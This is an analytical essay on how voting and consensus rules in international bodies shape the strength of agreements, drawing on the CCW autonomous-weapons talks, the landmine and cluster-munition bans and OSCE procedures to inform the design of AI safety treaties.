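# How decision rules in international bodies affect the strength of AI safety agreements

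## Decision rules and what makes an agreement strong

States make many of their joint commitments through international bodies: standing organisations such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), conferences called to write a single treaty, and regular meetings of a treaty's members. Each body has a decision rule, the procedure that determines how much agreement it needs to adopt, change or end a commitment. Some bodies need every member to agree. Others can act even if one state, or a third of the members, objects, and a few can bind a government that failed to object in time.

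An AI safety agreement would be a commitment among states about how developers build, test and release the most capable AI models. Only a few countries, the frontier states, host those developers, and the models change within months, which makes the decision rule more important. Giving every state a veto may produce a text too weak to constrain anyone, while majority voting may produce a strict text that the frontier states refuse to join. Governments have faced versions of this choice over weapons, shipping, aviation, health, the ozone layer and food standards, and they have begun to face it over AI.

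### Adopting, binding, updating, leaving

A rule can act at four points in the life of an agreement, and bodies often use different rules at different points.

Adoption settles a treaty's text. In March 2013, a United Nations conference on the arms trade could adopt its treaty only by consensus, and Syria, Iran and North Korea objected. The treaty's supporters then took it to the General Assembly, which can decide by vote. The Assembly adopted it a few days later by 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions, as *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* recounts.

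An adopted text does not necessarily bind anyone. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, and the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* notes that only Security Council resolutions can be binding. Most treaties bind only the states that ratify them, so a state that is outvoted on adoption can still stay out.

Agreements are updated later, often under a decision rule that is harder to meet. Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review it at periodic conferences, where they decide by consensus. The May 2026 conference ended without an agreed outcome. According to Global Issues' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus, raising arms race* (2026), no review conference has reaffirmed or strengthened the treaty's commitments for sixteen years, and the next one meets in 2031. The treaty itself stays in force throughout. Many treaties try to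 ease this problem by putting detailed standards in a technical annex, which members can change more easily than the main text. *Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of environmental agreements, says the usual reason is that scientific knowledge and conditions on the ground change faster than diplomats act.

The last point, leaving, affects the other three. A state that can leave easily can accept a rule under which it might lose votes. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue that weak states treat the right to leave as insurance, and they find exit clauses more often in organisations that decide by majority or weighted vote than in those that need unanimity.

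### The rules

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unanimity | Every member must vote in favour |
| Consensus | Members adopt a text without a vote if none of them formally objects |
| Consensus minus one | A decision stands although one state objects, usually the state it concerns |
| Qualified majority | More than half must vote in favour, for example two thirds, sometimes with a second condition such as population |
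| Double majority | A vote must pass in two groups of members, or on two measures, at once |
| Explicit acceptance | A change binds a state only after that state ratifies or formally accepts it |
| Tacit acceptance | An adopted change enters into force on a set date unless enough states object before then |
| Opt-out | A state may exempt itself from an adopted rule while the rule binds the others |

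The upper five rules determine whether a body can decide at all, while explicit acceptance, tacit acceptance and opt-outs determine whom the decision binds. A body therefore needs one rule of each kind, and the combination matters more than either rule alone. After a two-thirds vote, for example, explicit acceptance leaves every state free to ignore the result, while tacit acceptance puts the burden on the state that wants to stop it.

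Labels can also mislead about who holds a veto. The Council of the European Union normally needs 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population, which is both a qualified and a double majority, and no single government can block it. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) also uses a qualified majority, requiring 85% of votes for its most important decisions, but the United States holds about 17% of the votes and can block those decisions alone.

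Under consensus, silence lets a proposal through, whereas under unanimity an abstention defeats it. At the WTO, only an objection from a member present at the meeting can block consensus. *The meaning of consensus in the context of multilateral disarmament* (2026) describes how a government can join a consensus despite serious reservations and then record them in an "explanation of vote". Britain and France did this with a resolution on disarmament and development. They let it pass, though they might not have voted for its claim of a "symbiotic relationship" between the two, and then told the meeting that they found this central notion questionable.

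Consensus probably allows a little more to be adopted than unanimity would, but the adopted text commits governments to somewhat less. A government determined to block an agreement can do so under either rule.

### From unanimity to majorities, and partly back

Early international organisations required unanimity, on the view that nobody could bind a sovereign state against its will. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough research note, traces the first departures to the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Unanimity was impractical for these unions, their mandates were narrow enough for governments to give up a veto, and the experts who staffed them accepted being outvoted more readily than diplomats did. After the First World War, the League of Nations kept unanimity for most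 matters, while the International Labour Organization adopted majority voting. In the 1940s, the founders of the IMF and the World Bank chose weighted voting, under which a member's votes grow with its economic stake. Most of the new United Nations system used majority voting, but the five permanent members of the Security Council received vetoes.

The International Organization for Standardization also moved from unanimity to a majority rule in the 1970s, and the European Union did so in one policy area after another.

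Practice has differed from the written rules. Lockwood Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, notes that the General Assembly adopts roughly three quarters of its resolutions without a vote, although the UN Charter provides for majorities and doesn't mention consensus. The WTO also has a majority rule but hardly ever uses it. Lockwood Payton argues that this happens because members who expect to lose votes, often the powerful ones, ask for consensus.

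The United Nations negotiations on the law of the sea are the clearest case. Developing countries were in the majority and wanted simple majority voting. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the western European states would not negotiate on those terms, and a regime for the deep seabed would have achieved little without the few countries able to mine it. In 1974 the conference settled on a "gentleman's agreement" not to vote on any matter of substance until all efforts at consensus had failed. Before voting on a text, delegates had to decide by a two-thirds majority that consensus was out of reach. This gave the states that mattered most something close to a veto, even though the formal rule was still majority voting.

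### What counts as strong

The strength of an agreement depends on at least five things: how strict its standard is, whether it is legally binding, which states it covers, how quickly members can update it, and whether they comply. An agreement can be strong in some of these respects and weak in others. A General Assembly resolution can cover nearly every state without legally binding any of them. A strict, binding treaty among three countries may leave out the country whose conduct prompted it.

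Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), ran into the same difficulty when they tried to define an "ambitious" agreement. They count an agreement as more ambitious if it has more parties, covers more issues, regulates more strictly or places more authority above the state, other things being equal, but they concede that other things seldom are. If one agreement covers more issues and another regulates more strictly, it may be impossible to say which is more ambitious. Any overall ranking of decision rules therefore depends on the weight given to each component. For AI, speed of updating and coverage of the frontier states seem essential, because a strict test for last year's models, or one that binds only countries with no leading developers, would do little.

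### What a higher threshold costs

*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) treats the choice of voting threshold as a trade-off between decision costs and exploitation costs. Decision costs are the time, bargaining and side-payments needed to assemble enough votes. Exploitation costs are what a state loses when others outvote it against its interests. A higher threshold raises decision costs, because more states must agree, and lowers exploitation costs, because fewer states can be outvoted.

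Under unanimity, the strictest decision rule, no measure passes that would leave a consenting state worse off, so states join such bodies readily. But two kinds of useful measure fail. Some would benefit the winners more than they harm the losers, but fail because nobody has arranged compensation, which is awkward between governments. Others would benefit every member, but fail because one member holds out for a payment. Majority voting removes both obstacles, since the majority can outvote both the losers and the holdout. It also allows a majority to pass measures that harm the minority more than they benefit the majority, and states that foresee this may never join. Posner and Sykes find every existing voting system unsatisfactory, and they blame the difficulty of the design problem more than the selfishness of great powers.

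Their account leaves open why an outvoted government would comply, given that no police force enforces most treaties. Maggi and Morelli (2003) model this question in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*. In their model, N governments face a series of possible joint actions. Each action brings every member a benefit B, but only if all of them take part. Taking part has a low cost for some members (θL, less than B) and a high cost for others (θH, more than B). Suppose B is 1, the low cost is 0.5 and the high cost is 1.2, and there are two countries, one of each type. If both act, one gains 0.5 and the other loses 0.2, a joint gain of 0.3. Before knowing which cost they will face, both would want a rule that makes them act. In general, the group does best to act whenever the number of supporters reaches N(θH − B)/(θH − θL), rounded up. This threshold is nearly always some kind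 of majority rule.

Without enforcement, the country that stands to lose 0.2 can refuse to comply. It will comply only if it values the future cooperation it would forfeit more than what it would save today by refusing. Majority voting can therefore sustain itself if governments care enough about the future. Otherwise, the best self-sustaining rule is unanimity, because no government ever has to act against its own interest. In the model, majority voting suits bodies that decide often, have members who tend to want the same things, and can pay the losers. In intermediate cases, the best arrangement is unanimity for high-stakes questions and majority voting for low-stakes ones, which is roughly how the EU works.

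Maggi and Morelli assume that governments choose the decision rule before they know which side of future disputes they will be on. This assumption fits AI poorly. States with frontier AI companies would have a fairly good idea of their side, because limits on training or release would affect their companies first, and these states would expect to be outvoted.

### Five states and a scale

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose five states are negotiating a safety standard whose strictness runs from 0 to 10. Their preferred levels are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9. There is no standard yet, so they start from 0, and each state accepts any level at least as close to its preference as 0 is. The state that prefers 2 will therefore accept levels up to 4, and the state that prefers 4 will accept levels up to 8. The other three will accept any level on the scale.

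Under unanimity, the strictest text that states can adopt has a strictness of 4. The limit is the same under consensus if states object to any text they dislike. Under consensus minus one, the limit rises to 8 because the other states can adopt a text despite the most reluctant state's objection. With a majority of three out of five, the limit is 9, since no state wants a stricter text than that.

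The figure of 4 is the lowest common denominator, a text no stricter than the least willing member will accept. The political scientist Arild Underdal formulated this idea as the "law of the least ambitious program", and it has become a common explanation for weak environmental treaties. Hovi and Sprinz show that the law does not always hold, even under unanimity. For example, the order of votes can change the outcome. Suppose texts at 2 and 3 are both proposed. If the vote on 3 comes first, the reluctant state can veto it, knowing that the others will accept 2. If the vote on 2 comes first, the stricter states can veto it, knowing that the reluctant state still prefers 3 to no agreement.

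Pressure can also move a reluctant member when a decision needs unanimity. In the 1980s, an EU directive on large combustion plants required unanimity, and Britain was the least willing member. Other governments compensated Britain's allies until it stood alone, and it gave way. But in talks on catalytic converters for small cars, the reluctant group was larger and the talks stalled. The EU agreed on an ambitious standard after the decision rule had changed to majority voting.

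An agreement reached by majority rule may be weaker than the ceiling for that rule. If any state can propose amendments, a text at 6 beats a text at 9, because the states at 2, 4 and 6 all prefer it. The ceiling of 9 applies when the strictest state controls the draft and can present it as a final offer.

Now let the outvoted states leave, and measure the agreement by its strictness multiplied by the number of members that remain.

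| Rule | Strictest text | States that remain | Strictness × members | Same, if the state preferring 2 is indispensable | Same, if the state preferring 4 is indispensable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 4 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Consensus minus one | 8 | 4 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Three of five | 9 | 3 | 27 | 0 | 0 |

Consensus minus one does better because when the majority raises strictness from 8 to 9, it loses a member, which outweighs the gain in strictness. A far-sighted majority would stop at 8, which also gives 32, so the lower threshold does harm only if the majority goes further.

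The ranking changes in the last two columns, where one state is indispensable, meaning that the agreement achieves nothing without it. For an AI agreement, that might be a country whose developers could continue the work that everyone else had agreed to restrict. If the most reluctant state is indispensable, both of the rules that can outvote it score zero, and unanimity ranks first with a score of only 4. If the indispensable state is the one at 4, consensus minus one still works but the simple majority fails. Hovi and Sprinz report that Underdal later narrowed the law in the same way, so that only pivotal states have a real veto. Even a superpower may not be pivotal. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases entered into force without the United States.

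Indispensability is also a matter of degree. If the state at 2 has weight w and each of the others has weight 1, unanimity scores 4 × (4 + w), against 32 for consensus minus one. Unanimity comes out ahead only when w is greater than 4, meaning that the reluctant state matters more than the other four combined. That condition is hard to meet in most areas of international regulation, but one or two states might meet it in AI, where so few countries host leading developers.

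### When the strict rule already exists

The analysis so far starts from 0, where a veto can only weaken the result. Once a standard is in force, a veto can also prevent it from being weakened. Suppose the five states have reached 8, and a government proposes to loosen the standard to 5. The states at 2, 4 and 6 all prefer 5 to 8, so the change passes under majority rule. Under unanimity, the states at 8 and 9 can each block it. It also fails under consensus minus one, because two states object.

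Hovi and Sprinz give three real examples. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed economic sanctions. None did, and any permanent member could then veto lifting them, so the power to block passed from the sceptics of sanctions to their supporters. The convention on trade in endangered species requires a two-thirds vote to ban commerce in a species and another two-thirds vote to end the ban, so slightly over a third of the votes can keep a ban in place. In 1996 and 1997 Britain led an attempt to curb the powers of the European Court of Justice by amending the EU's treaties. The attempt failed because amendments required unanimity.

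A government that cannot loosen a rule may still be able to leave the agreement, so a rule that is hard to loosen offers less protection when leaving is easy. Hovi and Sprinz observe that quitting an environmental treaty is a much smaller step than quitting the European Union.

A veto also protects weak standards from change. Suppose the five states adopt a standard of 4 by unanimity, and new evidence then persuades some of them to seek 6. The state at 2 objects, and so does the state at 4, which already has the standard it wants. Under consensus minus one, the group could have moved from 0 to 8, but these two objections now keep it at 4. A majority of three could still raise the standard, but only as far as 8, because the state at 6 would rather keep the present standard than go higher. A modest first agreement can thus leave fewer states willing to accept a stricter one, and under a demanding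 rule for amendments it may be the only agreement those states get.

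## Consensus: the talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, bans or restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. It has 128 parties and works through protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, such as mines or blinding lasers. The parties adopt new protocols by consensus, so a single government can stop the others from adopting one within the convention, even though it would be free not to join that protocol.

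Since 2013 the parties have been discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. A large majority now wants a binding protocol, but a few states that build such weapons do not.

### Thirteen years of preparation

The parties held informal meetings of experts from 2014 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, which created no new obligations. One was that humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to these weapons. The December 2021 review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

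In 2023 the parties gave the expert group a new mandate, to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). An instrument can be a treaty or a declaration, so governments could draft rules for years without deciding whether they would be binding. The group's Dutch chair revised a "rolling text" from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that thought the text good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries held that view.

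The group finished its work in early September 2026 with an agreed text that defined the weapons. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) describes the text as a first step towards treaty talks, while *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) calls it heavily watered down. Løvold works for Lex International, an organisation that campaigns for new international law, and has given the most detailed public account of the drafting.

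Nobody votes in such a meeting. The chair puts a draft on a screen, and delegations ask for changes. Disputed words go into square brackets with the alternatives beside them, and the brackets stay until one side gives way. An objecting delegation does not need allies or even a good argument, since it can say that its government has not instructed it to agree.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

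The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a treaty to start by the end of that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch them. According to Løvold, the main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states preferred a one-year deadline.

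Jurist, a legal news service, reports that by the middle of the week the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The campaign has an interest in reporting a high number, but Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) also puts support at around 100 countries.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia held that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and had argued in an earlier working paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Israel opposed a treaty too. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that all three considered existing law sufficient. The majority replied that governments had not written the laws of war with automated targeting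 in mind.

Even the agenda needed consensus, and Russia blocked it on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Observers at CCW meetings include the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaign groups, many of which want a treaty. Reuters reported that Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. The conference had only five days, and lost time does more harm to the side that wants a decision.

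Løvold's account makes it possible to follow the mandate as it shrank.

| When | What the parties would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate, by 2028 | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate", in brackets | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments", in brackets |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
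| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol; then a partly binding instrument, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument |

Nobody at the talks seemed sure what a "framework protocol" was. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

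Under the final mandate, the expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The parties will decide only afterward, again by consensus, whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Little of the original proposal remains except the 2028 date. Since 2023, the parties have moved from formulating the elements of an instrument to drafting the instrument itself.

Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Thöni expects the next two years to establish which autonomous weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which ones states could regulate. That would be useful even in a non-binding text. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules.

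### Did consensus cause the weak result?

Many of the treaty's supporters blame the decision rule. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, said the consensus principle had led to "an empty agreement". The Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) also links the rule to weak terms that every country can accept.

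Under a two-thirds rule, a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol would have needed the votes of 86 of the 128 parties. If the 98 states on the campaign's list were all parties and all voted in favour, it would have passed with 12 votes to spare. Some of those states were only open to a protocol, and governments may more readily support a proposal that they expect someone else to block. But a simple majority requires only 65 votes, so the proposal would still have passed under that rule if 33 of the 98 had dropped out.

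The same rule has also produced strict texts. In 1995 the CCW parties agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind people, before armies had fielded them, and the United States, Russia and China all later accepted the ban. No major power was relying on those lasers, whereas the objectors in 2026 were large arms producers that wanted to develop the weapons in question without restrictions. Consensus gave them control over the mandate, but it did not cause their opposition. If they had been outvoted, they would still have objected and could have refused to join the protocol.

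Any supporter of a treaty could also have blocked the final text under the consensus rule, but none did. The expert group's mandate was running out in 2026, so a conference without agreement could have left it with no task. That would have hurt the treaty's supporters more than Russia. A diplomat from one of the supporting countries told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". As in the five-state example, the government most comfortable with having no agreement determined how strong the text could be.

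It is harder to say how much of the result was due to Russia alone. Reuters attributes the weakened outcome to Russia's opposition, while Løvold and Jurist also blame the United States. When one objection is enough to block a proposal, other opponents never have to show how strongly they would have resisted. A rule that let the parties override one objector would have helped only if the United States and Israel had then dropped their objections.

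### Votes without obligations

In the UN General Assembly, the same majority can pass a resolution. Disarmament resolutions go first to the Assembly's First Committee and then to the full Assembly, and both often vote on them. In 2025 the committee put 49 of its 63 texts to a recorded vote, according to the United Nations.

The First Committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (CADE, *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*). The United States voted in favour, Russia and India voted against, and China and Israel abstained. Support has hardly changed since. The full General Assembly passed a resolution in 2024 with 166 votes in favour, according to the United Nations, and another in December 2025 by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). In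 October 2026, a few weeks before the Review Conference, the First Committee approved the latest resolution with 163 votes in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

These majorities are much larger than the 98 states in Geneva, partly because the Assembly has more members than the CCW and partly because the resolutions demand so little. The first requested that the Secretary-General collect the views of governments, companies and others for a report. The 2024 resolution did more, setting up talks in New York that were open to all states for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The 2025 resolution sent the question back to the CCW, where every opponent has a veto, by calling on the parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted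 in Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

A large vote in the Assembly is therefore poor evidence of what governments would accept as law. The United States could support the 2023 resolution and still oppose a treaty three years later because the resolution did not commit it to one.

The Assembly can go further and call a treaty conference by majority vote. It did this for nuclear weapons, and in 2017 the conference voted 122 to 1 to adopt a treaty prohibiting them. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty.

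### Leaving the forum: landmines and cluster munitions

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should now consider a process outside the CCW. Governments have used such a process twice before, each time after the CCW had failed to agree on a ban.

In May 1996 the CCW's parties adopted a protocol that restricted landmines, for example by requiring that they be detectable, but did not ban them. Canada then invited the governments that wanted a ban to write one themselves. The rules of the final conference, in Oslo in September 1997, allowed a two-thirds majority to adopt the text. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and withdrew when it did not get them. The Mine Ban Treaty opened for signature that December, nineteen months after the weaker protocol was adopted. Norway led a similar process to ban cluster munitions, which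 scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and governments adopted the ban in Dublin in May 2008.

The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions are strict and binding, but critics usually point out that such treaties leave out the states that matter most. About 160 states belong to the landmine treaty and more than 100 to the cluster munitions treaty, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel belong to neither. In Ukraine, Russia has laid landmines on a vast scale, and both armies have fired cluster munitions, including some that the United States supplied to Ukraine.

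States outside a treaty can also drive members to leave it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which is not a party, after the treaty's rules had begun to constrain their military planning. Lithuania has also left the cluster munitions treaty.

Still, the members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the ban has had some effect on the United States, which never joined. In 2014 the US government promised to stop using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula, but the promise was easy to withdraw, and the first Trump administration dropped it in 2020.

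A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably achieve less. Inspectors can count mines and watch an army destroy them, whereas autonomy is often a matter of software, which an army could add to drones it already owns. But the weapons are not confined to the big producers. Le Poidevin reports that forces have used semi-autonomous, AI-assisted weapons in Sudan as well as in Ukraine and the Middle East, so a treaty that bound buyers and users could still matter in some wars. Limits on training the most capable AI models would lack even this advantage. Giving up landmines makes a country's own fields safer whatever its neighbours do, but restricting AI training at home gives it little protection if a frontier state carries on.

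But the reply assumes that consensus would eventually bring in the military powers. In the five-state example, unanimity could be the better rule because the most reluctant state would accept something. If the United States and Russia will accept no binding rule, waiting for them leaves their weapons as unregulated as a treaty without them would, and it leaves every other state's weapons unregulated too. The argument for staying in the CCW depends on the chance that they will accept a modest binding protocol in 2028.

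The landmine case suggests that this chance has some value. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel all accepted the 1996 protocol, which disappointed supporters of a ban. It still binds them, while the stricter treaty binds most other countries. Together, the two texts cover more than either could alone, and governments did not have to use the same decision rule for both.

This arrangement failed for cluster munitions. After the 2008 ban, the United States and other large producers supported a weaker protocol within the CCW. In November 2011 about fifty states, many of them already committed to the ban, refused to join a consensus on the protocol because they thought it would legitimise weapons they had outlawed. As a result, the countries with the largest stockpiles still had no treaty limits specific to cluster munitions.

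## Consensus minus one: the OSCE

In the weapons talks, a single objection could block a decision. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) also decides by consensus, but a written exception lets it set aside one state's objection.

The OSCE has 57 participating states across Europe, Central Asia and North America, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States. It began in 1973 as a Cold War forum called the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) and took its present name in 1995. Its commitments on borders, security and human rights are politically binding, which means no court can enforce them.

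Members looked for ways around a lone objector long before they had a rule for doing so. In July 1983 Malta blocked the closing document of a conference in Madrid. Zagorski (2022) recounts in *A Contested Consensus Rule* that the other 34 states considered endorsing the text through separate national statements, which would have left the consensus rule formally intact. Malta gave way in September.

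### The Prague rule

By January 1992 Yugoslavia was breaking up in war, and it could veto any CSCE response. Foreign ministers meeting in Prague agreed on an exception to the consensus rule. The CSCE's *Second Meeting of the Council* (1992) allows ministers or a committee of senior officials to take "appropriate action", "if necessary in the absence of the consent of the State concerned", when that state has committed "clear, gross and uncorrected violations of relevant CSCE commitments". The ministers adopted the exception by consensus, so any government could have blocked it.

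The rule permits only "political declarations or other political steps", which must apply "outside the territory of the State concerned". Members can condemn a government or shut it out of their meetings, but they cannot send observers across its border without its permission. The ministers asked a later meeting in Helsinki to work out how to apply the rule, but Zagorski says members never pursued this. The text does not specify who decides whether a violation is clear and gross, so in practice all the other states have to agree that it is.

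The rule is also much narrower than consensus minus one in the five-state example, where four states could adopt a stricter standard over the fifth's objection. Under the Prague rule, a state loses its veto only if it has broken an existing commitment, so a state that honours its commitments can still block a new proposal.

### Yugoslavia's empty chair

The CSCE first applied the rule within four months. On 12 May 1992 the senior officials decided that until 30 June they would act on the war in Bosnia without the consent of Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro. Yugoslavia lost its veto on that subject but kept its seat. The Yugoslav diplomat Djoric (1992) forwarded Belgrade's response to the United Nations in *Letter dated 13 May 1992 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i*. The response described the decision as a compromise, reached after days of negotiation, that Yugoslavia "could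 neither accept" nor prevent.

In July the members went further and suspended Yugoslavia. *The OSCE suspension of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia* (Perry, 1998) sets out the terms. Yugoslav delegates could not attend meetings or join debates, but they still received every document, could circulate their own papers and had a pigeon-hole for their mail. Yugoslavia still owed its share of the budget, 0.55% from 1993, and the other members still expected it to honour its commitments.

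The members were to review the suspension by 13 October 1992. Yugoslavia did not return until 7 November 2000, and members have never used the rule again, according to the OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State*. Russia generally favoured reinstatement during those years, but lifting the suspension also needed agreement, so the states that wanted to keep Yugoslavia out could now block its return.

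The suspension seems to have had little influence on Belgrade. Perry finds that it had no specific effect on Yugoslavia's relations with other organisations, and the sanctions against the country came from separate decisions. In September 1992 the CSCE had placed missions in Kosovo and two other regions of Serbia and Montenegro. Belgrade refused to extend them in 1993, and their return became the basic condition for readmission. Yugoslav officials replied that the missions could come back once the suspension ended. The two sides were still arguing about which should happen first in the summer of 1998, when Kosovo was already at war. Although the members could suspend Yugoslavia without its consent, they needed its consent to keep monitors in Kosovo. Yugoslavia was readmitted only after President Slobodan Milošević had fallen.

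### Why not Russia?

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 seems to meet the Prague test easily. That June, Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, called for Russia's suspension, noting that the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, had already expelled it. Experts quoted in *Ukraine calls for suspending Russia from the OSCE* (Liechtenstein, 2022) agreed that the war justified suspension but doubted that it could pass.

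The usual explanation is that the Prague rule discounts only one objection, so the other 56 states must all go along. Just Security's *When Authoritarians Undermine Multilateral Institutions* concludes that the OSCE cannot expel a state that has even one supporter, as Russia has in Belarus. Liechtenstein names Armenia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan as other likely objectors. Belarus supported the invasion and might itself qualify for suspension, but Russia and Belarus could each block a decision against the other, as could any two violators that support each other.

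Yugoslavia had no such protection. Friesendorf and Wolff (2022) point out in *Options for dealing with Russia in the OSCE* that it was not powerful and had no strong allies at the time. Even Russia, traditionally close to Belgrade, did not block the suspension.

Kuleba argued that if no suitable procedure existed, members should create one. But they would have to adopt it by consensus. Vogel (2024), in *Troubled Waters*, expects that states other than Russia would also veto an attempt to exclude Russia or Belarus by abolishing consensus. They might do so because, as Zagorski explains, small states outside any alliance have always relied on consensus for influence they would otherwise lack.

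A looser threshold might not have been enough either. The Helsinki Commission's *Challenges in the OSCE* (2017) describes a proposal from the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly for "approximate consensus", which would require the support of at least 90% of the states, together providing 90% of the budget. With 57 members, that means 52 states, so Russia could still block a decision if all five of the potential allies on Liechtenstein's list joined it. The budget condition would also give a veto to any state that pays more than a tenth of the budget, as the United States does.

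But arithmetic may not fully explain why Russia remained a member, because most governments did not want to expel it. Western diplomats told Liechtenstein that expulsion had little support, since most members preferred to keep a forum in which they could talk to Moscow. Friesendorf and Wolff warn that if Russia left, its allies and several other governments might follow, leaving a "rump OSCE" without its main purpose. Russia is indispensable to a European security forum in the sense used earlier. Because the majority never pushed for expulsion, we cannot know how many of Russia's supposed allies would have kept opposing it.

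Keeping Russia in the OSCE has allowed it to block important decisions. In 2022 it blocked the annual budget, forcing the organisation to operate on monthly instalments of the previous one, and ended the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine by refusing to extend it. It also blocked Estonia's bid to chair the organisation in 2024. Russia was still a member in December 2026, when foreign ministers met to choose the next chair, and Euronews' *OSCE summit seeks its new presidency amid improbable unanimity* (2026) rated their chances of agreeing as poor.

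### Inquiries that nobody can block

OSCE members have used the Moscow Mechanism more than the Prague rule. The mechanism, agreed in 1991, is not designed to override any state. It allows a small group of states to start an expert inquiry into human rights in another state. Six of the 57 members can be enough to start one, whereas the Prague rule requires nearly all of them to agree.

Benedek (2025), in *The Moscow Mechanism of the OSCE*, explains the steps. A state first asks another to invite a mission of experts. If the other state refuses, the first can still send up to three investigators with the support of at least five more states. In a particularly serious case, a state with nine supporters can skip the request. The accused government may appoint one of the experts, but if it does not within six days, the expert chosen by the requesting states works alone. The report is due within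 two weeks. The OSCE's ambassadors then discuss it but do not have to adopt it, so the accused state has no decision to veto.

ODIHR, the OSCE's human rights office, had counted seventeen uses of the Moscow Mechanism before states began another inquiry in May 2026. Nine of the eighteen came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In six of those nine, states asked Ukraine, rather than Russia, to invite experts to investigate what Russia was doing to Ukrainians. Ukraine agreed and chose a team of three, so Russia's refusal to cooperate could not reduce the mission to one person. The drawback is that one party to the war picks the investigators.

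The procedure can be fast. In the latest of these inquiries, forty-one states made the request on 14 May 2026 and three experts presented their findings on 9 July, according to ODIHR's *Experts present Moscow Mechanism report on Ukrainian children to OSCE Permanent Council* (2026). The experts examined Russia's indoctrination and military training of Ukrainian children. The Norwegian government's *Joint Statement on the Report by the Experts* (2026), which gives the view of the states that asked for the inquiry, quotes the finding that these practices and the forcible transfer of children "may amount to crimes against humanity". Earlier that year, 24 states had used the faster route against Georgia. According to JAMnews' *Georgia’s government called the critical OSCE Moscow Mechanism report biased* (2026), the resulting report of some 217 pages documented political prisoners and the persecution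 of protesters, and the Georgian government called it biased.

Some inquiries have led to action outside the OSCE. A 1993 mission proposed a war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and the UN Security Council later created one. After a 2020 report on Belarus, a group of states backed a new body that collects evidence of torture and other crimes for future prosecutions. Benedek wrote that report and worked on two others, so he has some stake in the procedure's reputation. He nevertheless acknowledges that governments under investigation have usually refused to cooperate, and that joint follow-up by the OSCE is "nearly impossible" because it requires consensus. The investigators rely on witnesses, open sources and satellite images, which would reveal much less about AI training inside a data centre.

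### New texts over one objection

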